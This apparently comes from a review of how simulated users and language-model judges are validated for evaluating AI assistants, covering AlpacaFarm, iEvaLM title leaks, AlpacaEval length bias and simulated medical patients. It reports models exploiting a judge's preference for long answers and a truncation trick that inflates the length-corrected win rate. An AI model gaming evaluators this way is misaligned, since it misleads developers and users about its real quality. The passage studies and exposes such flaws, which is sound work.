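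Changing the simulator affects agents' rankings less than their success rates. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tests assistants that offer help before anyone asks. Simulated users accepted 49.5% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's offers when Claude also played the user, and about 80% when GPT-5 mini or a small Qwen model did. Claude had the highest acceptance rate of the four assistants with each simulator. *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026) also reports that agents' rankings stayed stable when the researchers replaced the models that played the user and judged the results.

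A simulator may favour assistants built on the same model. In *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well assistants respond to people's emotions, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took turns as the simulated user, and each gave its own model a higher score than the other did. After the researchers removed those two models, the two simulators' rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with each other. Their correlations with a human ranking were lower, at 0.82 and 0.70.

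### From nine assistants to eighteen

Dou and colleagues validated their simulators on nine assistants, all from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They then used the best simulators to rank 18 assistants, about half of which were new and had no human ratings. The top three, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus, were all new.

One reason to doubt that the validation still holds is that the best assistants are closer together. If a simulator's errors are unrelated to quality, its correlation with the true scores is

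r = s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the assistants' true scores (their standard deviation) and e is the spread of the simulator's errors. With errors of 5 points and assistants that differ by 15, the correlation is 0.95. With the same errors and assistants that differ by only 3, it is 0.51. The simulator hasn't become worse, but the shop is asking it to make a finer distinction. In the new ranking, 17 of the 18 assistants scored between 8.82 and 9.10 out of 10 for conversations about documents.

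New assistants may also fail in ways the old ones didn't. A simulator that learned to object to wrong answers may not react to an assistant that answers correctly but takes unwanted actions. GPT-4o, which graded the tutoring, may also have trouble because the assistants it graded may know more mathematics than it does.

In the ranking, simulated students reached the right answer on 48% of the problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro as their tutor, and on 76% with the much smaller GPT-4o mini. Gemini may really have been the worse tutor in this test, because the researchers had limited its reasoning to the minimum, or GPT-4o, which played the students, may have responded badly to Gemini's way of teaching. Deciding between these explanations would require data from real students.

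Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, measured how much harder it is to rank agents that perform similarly. They tested 25 agent versions, built from 14 models, on customer-service tasks. A simulated customer talked to each agent, and a language model rated the conversation. The ranking by these ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with the ranking by the benchmark's own check of task success, and 0.93 when a different model played the customer. But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 points apart, the ratings favoured the worse one 31% of the time, compared with under 1% for wider gaps. Among the better half of the agents, 55% of pairs were within 10 points of each other.

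This test used the benchmark's check as its reference rather than people's opinions. The 31% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 50%, though even 12% is far above the rate for wider gaps.

Results for systems of similar quality may not hold from one set of tasks to the next. *AutoSim* reports that, among only the six search systems closest in quality, its simulated searcher put 10 of 15 pairs in the right order on conversations from 2023 and 14 of 15 on conversations from 2024.

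Rankings of simulators by how lifelike they are seem to hold fairly well with new assistants. In *MirrorBench* (2026), the order stayed nearly the same with three different assistants. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their τ-bench study with Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 as the agent. The five simulators they tried kept the same order on the User-Sim Index, except for two that had nearly equal scores the first time.

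Their calibration errors didn't keep the same order. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from the worst of the five, at 0.339, to the best, at 0.105, with the Gemini agent. But the researchers didn't recruit people to talk to the Gemini agent, so they compared its simulated results with GPT-5.2's human ones. The lower error shows that Gemini's success with GPT-3.5 Turbo was close to GPT-5.2's success with people, but not how well Gemini would do with people.

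### When to check again

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating a validation whenever the configuration changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. They also found that a correction fitted on part of their data didn't work on the rest, so a developer can't count on adjusting an old validation for a new situation. How much work a new check takes depends on what changed.

If the shop changes only the model or the instructions behind its simulated customers, it doesn't need new human data. It can run the new simulator on assistants that real customers have already used and compare the results with those from the real customers. The shop can repeat this check after every change, as long as the old assistants still run. Developers can retire the models they rent to companies, however, and Seshadri and colleagues couldn't use Claude 3.5 Sonnet for this reason.

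Validating a simulator for a new kind of task or customer requires new human conversations. About 100 conversations with the new group would measure the success rate to within roughly 10 points either way, which is enough to detect a simulated success rate that is 18 points too high.

Whether a new version of the assistant needs another validation depends more on the gap in simulated success rate between versions than on the number of releases. If the assistant still has a much higher simulated success rate than the next-best version after a minor update, the last validation is probably good enough. If the two best versions are within the simulator's usual error of each other, the shop needs people to choose between them each time. A small human check is also worth doing when the underlying model changes, even if the simulated results look good, because the new model may fail in ways that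 the old check didn't cover.

The smaller set of human-tested tasks that Zhou and colleagues recommend should cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks. Kantharuban and Mueller propose to reduce recruitment by building simulated users from recorded conversations and having them talk to newer agents. A developer can first check that these simulated users, when talking to the original agent, reproduce the successes and failures of the original conversations. This would catch poor copies of real users, but the recordings don't show how the same person would have reacted to the new agent.

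## Simulators that passed their checks and still misled

A simulated user can mislead researchers even with the same kinds of tasks and assistants used to validate it. Zhou and colleagues planted their ten faults on purpose, but similar faults have appeared by accident in published research. In the first three cases below, researchers had compared the simulator with people and found a good match. In the fourth, on medical advice, they reported no earlier comparison with the public, so it shows what an unchecked simulator can get wrong.

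### An annotator that was too consistent

*AlpacaFarm* first used a single GPT-4 prompt as its simulated annotator, before settling on a pool of 13 annotators. The single annotator was set to give the same answer whenever it saw the same input. It agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers about as often as another crowdworker did, so it passed the usual check for labels.

The developers then compared PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, three ways of optimising an assistant against a reward model. They increased optimisation, through more PPO training or more candidate answers, and recorded the assistant's win rate. They did this separately with crowdworkers, the noisy pool and the single prompt, using the same source each time to label the training data and judge the results.

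The win rate eventually fell when training used labels from crowdworkers or the noisy pool, a sign of over-optimisation, but never when it used labels from the single prompt. A developer who trusted the single-prompt result would have trained for far too long. The best PPO assistant trained on the pool's labels came from step 40 of a 390-step run.

The single prompt also ranked best-of-1,024 well ahead of PPO. With people, PPO led by about four points. The 95% interval for that lead runs from roughly −0.5 to 9 points, so people may not prefer PPO, but they are very unlikely to favor best-of-1,024 by much.

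The probable cause is that the single prompt's labels were too consistent. Only 10% of them departed from the majority, compared with 35% of people's. Suppose the shop's customers choose the reply they like less in 30% of comparisons, and a simulator does so in 10%. The shop would need about nine times as many labels from customers as from the simulator to find out, with equal certainty, which of two kinds of reply is preferred. With the same number of labels, a reward model trained on customers' choices therefore makes more mistakes than one trained on the simulator's, and heavy optimisation exploits those mistakes. A reward model trained on the single prompt's labels is close to a copy of the judge, so it has few mistakes to exploit.

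The developers offer this only as a hypothesis. In its favour, over-optimisation also seemed to appear when they added random reversals without using several annotators, and it was strongest when they did both.

The researchers found the problem themselves and replaced the annotator, so the case shows how a simulator can mislead, not that it misled the field. The single prompt was still better than the noisy pool for training an assistant for release.

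### Film recommendations that gave away the title

A conversational recommender asks people what they like and then suggests something. Researchers used to test these systems on recorded conversations, in which the system had to name the same film as the human recommender. This was unfair to ChatGPT, which often asked a question instead and never got an answer. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation for Conversational Recommendation*, therefore built iEvaLM, which adds a simulated user:

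1. The simulator, an older OpenAI model, receives the titles of the target films as its preferences.
2. The recommender reads part of a recorded conversation and continues it with the simulator for up to five rounds.
3. The simulator answers questions about what it wants and accepts a list of suggestions only if a target film is on it.
4. The researchers calculate Recall@10, which measures how often the target appears among the recommender's top ten suggestions.

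On ReDial, a collection of 10,006 conversations about films, ChatGPT's Recall@10 rose from 0.174 in the old test to 0.440 when it could chat freely with the simulator. The score reached 0.536 when ChatGPT asked about fixed attributes such as genre.

The simulator passed two checks against people. First, judges compared its side of whole conversations with that of the original human users, and found the simulator more natural in 35% of comparisons, less natural in 17%, and tied in the rest. Then five people took the simulator's place and talked to four recommenders, using 100 examples. The recommenders ranked in the same order with real and simulated users, and ChatGPT's Recall@10 was 0.56 with people and 0.46 with the simulator. Wang and colleagues concluded that the simulator was a reliable alternative to human evaluators.

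Zhu, Huang and Sang (2024), in *How Reliable is Your Simulator?*, reran the test and found two leaks. Some of the recorded conversations already contained the target film's title, and the simulator sometimes revealed it. They first recalculated the scores without the successes that involved a leak, then built another simulator that is given only the target's attributes until the recommender finds the film. The table shows Recall@10 on ReDial.

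| Recommender | iEvaLM | iEvaLM, leaked successes removed | Simulator without titles | Simulator without titles, leaked successes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.539 | 0.271 | 0.490 | 0.458 |
| UniCRS | 0.454 | 0.245 | 0.284 | 0.223 |
| KBRD | 0.229 | 0.143 | 0.170 | 0.117 |
| BARCOR | 0.190 | 0.187 | 0.205 | 0.195 |

Removing the leaked successes cut ChatGPT's Recall@1, which counts only the top suggestion, from 0.220 to 0.044. KBRD dropped from third place to last because it had benefited from the leaks, while BARCOR hardly had.

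However, removing the leaked successes probably overcorrects, because it discards some films the recommender might have found without help while keeping its failures. The simulator without titles is a fairer test, and ChatGPT kept most of its score there. Even with the remaining leaks removed, its score of 0.458 is far above the 0.174 from the old test. ChatGPT's improvement therefore seems largely real, but UniCRS lost more than a third of its score when the simulator no longer had the titles.

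It is less clear that talking to the simulated user caused ChatGPT's improvement. Zhu and colleagues found that a large share of the recommenders' successes came in the first round, before the simulator had sent any messages. Checking the simulator's messages does little to validate a result that depends mostly on the recorded conversation.

The comparison with real users couldn't reveal the leaks because the people in it had the same instructions, based on the same target films. The results showed that people and the simulator behaved similarly when both were given the answer, but someone who wants a film recommendation normally doesn't know the title in advance.

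According to *Prompt Optimization for User Simulation in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026), simulated film viewers that rely on prompts tend to accept most suggestions whatever their stated preferences, while real users reject nearly half. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Generative User Simulators for Conversational Recommendation* (2024) proposes five tests for such simulators and describes them as necessary but not sufficient, so a simulator that passes may still have a fault they don't cover.

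Information can also leak from later in a conversation. Developers who want a simulator they can set to play, say, a frustrated customer sometimes train it on conversations labelled after the conversations ended. The labels then partly reflect what the assistant did. Suppose most frustrated customers in the shop's records had dealt with an assistant that lost their order. A simulator set to "frustrated" may then behave as if its order is lost, even when a new assistant has found it.

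Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues call this look-ahead bias in *Controllable User Simulation* (2026). They prove that the bias can make the variance of the evaluation results grow geometrically when the tested assistant behaves differently from the recorded one. Dou and colleagues ran a similar risk when they extracted profiles from the conversations they wanted to reproduce.

### Judges that reward length

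AlpacaFarm's simulated judges led to AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard for chat models. GPT-4 Turbo judges each model's answers to 805 instructions against those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. Across 38 models, the ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking.

AlpacaFarm's developers had also checked whether annotators preferred longer answers. People preferred the longer answer 62% of the time and the simulated annotators 64%, so the developers saw no need to correct for length.

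In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked models to answer either in as much detail as possible or as concisely as possible. Against its own ordinary answers, GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons when it was detailed and 22.9% when it was concise. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%, above the 23.6% for GPT-4's ordinary answers.

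Such errors can occur even when the rank correlation is high. If one of 38 models ranked 20 places too high and the others stayed in order, Spearman's correlation would still be 0.95. Length may also be a fairly good sign of quality until developers start training models to do well on the leaderboard, because writing more then becomes an easy way to gain points.

To remove the effect, Dubois and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the judge's choices:

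P(model preferred) = logistic(q + φ × tanh(L / s) + t)

Here logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a probability. q is the model's quality relative to the baseline, and t accounts for some instructions being harder than others. L is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ measures how strongly length affects the judge. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra paragraph affects the judge less than the one before. Setting L to zero estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been equally long.

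| Model | Average length (characters) | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 2,049 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Snorkel's tuned Mistral model, best of 16 answers | 2,616 | 34.9% | 30.0% | −8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0% | 40.4% | +5 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 1,140 | 15.8% | 30.2% | +20 |

The original leaderboard placed Snorkel's model above Claude 3 Opus, and the correction reversed them. The biggest falls were among open models trained with human-feedback methods. Dubois and colleagues say this is consistent with open models exploiting the judge's preference for length. Unlike AlpacaFarm's single prompt, this judge was already widely used when researchers measured the problem.

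After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, ordinary and detailed prompts. The correlation with Chatbot Arena rose to 0.98, but the evidence for that improvement is weaker (p = 0.07). The study included no human comparison of the detailed and concise answers, so some of the original effect may be a reasonable preference for detail. Chatbot Arena voters may also like long answers.

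The correction created a new way to cheat. If a developer cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left only the good ones at full length, the statistical model could attribute the failures to length. Truncating answers this way raised the corrected win rate to 25.9%, compared with 3.7% on the original measure. Limiting φ reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

Developers still use the corrected score. *SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference training, reports it alongside the raw win rate. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that one model's corrected win rate still varied from 23% to 29% depending on the requested length.

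The preference for length also appears in newer kinds of tests, such as *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which covers spoken conversation. In that test, people favoured longer responses by 12.9 points and language-model judges by 17.3. People share most of the judges' preference, so a correction that removed the whole effect of length would go too far. Length can also affect judges' accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that accuracy generally fell as length increased on three of six datasets, but not on a creative-writing one.

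Correcting for length leaves other biases in place. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) had judges rate answers on five criteria as well as overall, and found that the overall scores followed the style scores almost perfectly. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured models from their own families, and that adjusting for length hardly changed the estimates of this bias.

Models that judge answers about images can pass a check in a similar way. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judges that scored above 65% on a standard test set. The more informative answer was correct in 68% of the items, so a judge could score 68% by always choosing it and ignoring the image. When the researchers changed the test set so that the more informative answer was wrong in half of the items, the judges' accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A developer who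 had relied on the first score might have chosen an assistant that gives detailed but inaccurate descriptions of images.

### Simulated patients with no earlier check

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom everyday medical scenarios. For each scenario, participants chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

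The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. They adapted the prompt from published work on testing medical models and report no earlier comparison of these simulated patients with members of the public. In the table, the human figures are upper limits and the rest are averages over the three assistants.

| | Assistant given the whole scenario | Simulated patients | Real participants |
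|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

The simulation captured just over half of the drop in naming conditions and none of the drop in choosing what to do. It could also have led a developer to conclude wrongly that the assistants help. The published odds ratio implies that somewhat under half of the control group named a relevant condition, so the simulated rate of 60.7% makes the assistants look better than an ordinary web search. Real people who used the assistants did significantly worse than the control group.

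Real conversations lost information in both directions. The researchers read 30 of them closely. In 16, the participant's first message left out relevant details, and only seven of those participants added more later. The assistants mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, but participants often left it out of their final answer. A simulated patient has the whole scenario in its instructions and is probably better than a real participant at recognising a good suggestion.

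The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, they chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none. Their results still partly predicted how real people would do. With GPT-4o as the assistant, people were about 33 percentage points more successful in scenarios where the simulation always succeeded than in those where it always failed. The relationship was weaker for Command R+, and there was none for naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten scenarios per assistant.

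Bean and colleagues conclude that developers should test medical assistants with real users before releasing them. The assistants in their study date from 2024, and the participants were imagining the symptoms, so today's patients might do better or worse. The study supports testing with real users over the simulator they used, but it doesn't show that every simulator would fail. In *ChatBench* (2025), a simulated user based on GPT-4o also greatly overestimated how often people reach the right answer with an AI's help, because it didn't make their mistakes. Training it on real conversations raised its correlation with people's results by 22 to 26 points.

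### Checks that would have caught the errors

Responses from AlpacaFarm's single prompt and from the simulated patients both varied less than real people's. A developer can detect this by running the simulator several times on the same items and comparing its inconsistency with people's. AlpacaFarm made this comparison, but it can't be the only check, because random errors can make a simulator as inconsistent as people without making its labels useful.

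The simulated patients' results alone were reason for suspicion. If an assistant helped half of the patients in a scenario, all ten attempts would have the same result only about once in 500 times. A pilot with 100 human conversations would have confirmed the problem, since simulated patients and human participants differed by at least 26 percentage points in how often they named conditions. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 for up to two scenarios, so payments for such a pilot would come to little more than £110.

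Leaked titles are easier to find than look-ahead bias, since a program can check whether the target appears in a conversation before the recommender names it. A developer could also test a dummy recommender that only repeats titles already mentioned. If it scores well, the test is leaking titles. Look-ahead bias can't be found by searching for a single word, but a developer could look for it by running the simulator with the good and bad recommenders that Meshi and colleagues used. If the simulator expresses equal frustration with both, it is following its label and not reacting to the conversation.

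A developer can find errors that favour one kind of system by changing a single feature and leaving the rest alone. Dubois and colleagues did this by asking a model for more detail, and the same test would have exposed the judge's preference for length if it had been run when AlpacaEval began. Developers also need people's choices to measure how much of that preference is bias. If people chose GPT-4 Turbo's detailed answers over its ordinary ones 55% of the time, about nine of the judge's 14 extra points would be bias. Judges of images can be tested in a similar way, with a test set in which the more informative answer is wrong half the time. It also helps to use judges that took no part in training, since the judges in Suh and colleagues' experiment indicated gains that people didn't see.

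All of these tests require the developer to suspect a particular fault. Where human rankings of several systems exist, the developer can instead look for what the systems that the simulator misplaces most have in common. In AlpacaEval, several of the models that the original judge ranked far too low were among those with the shortest answers.
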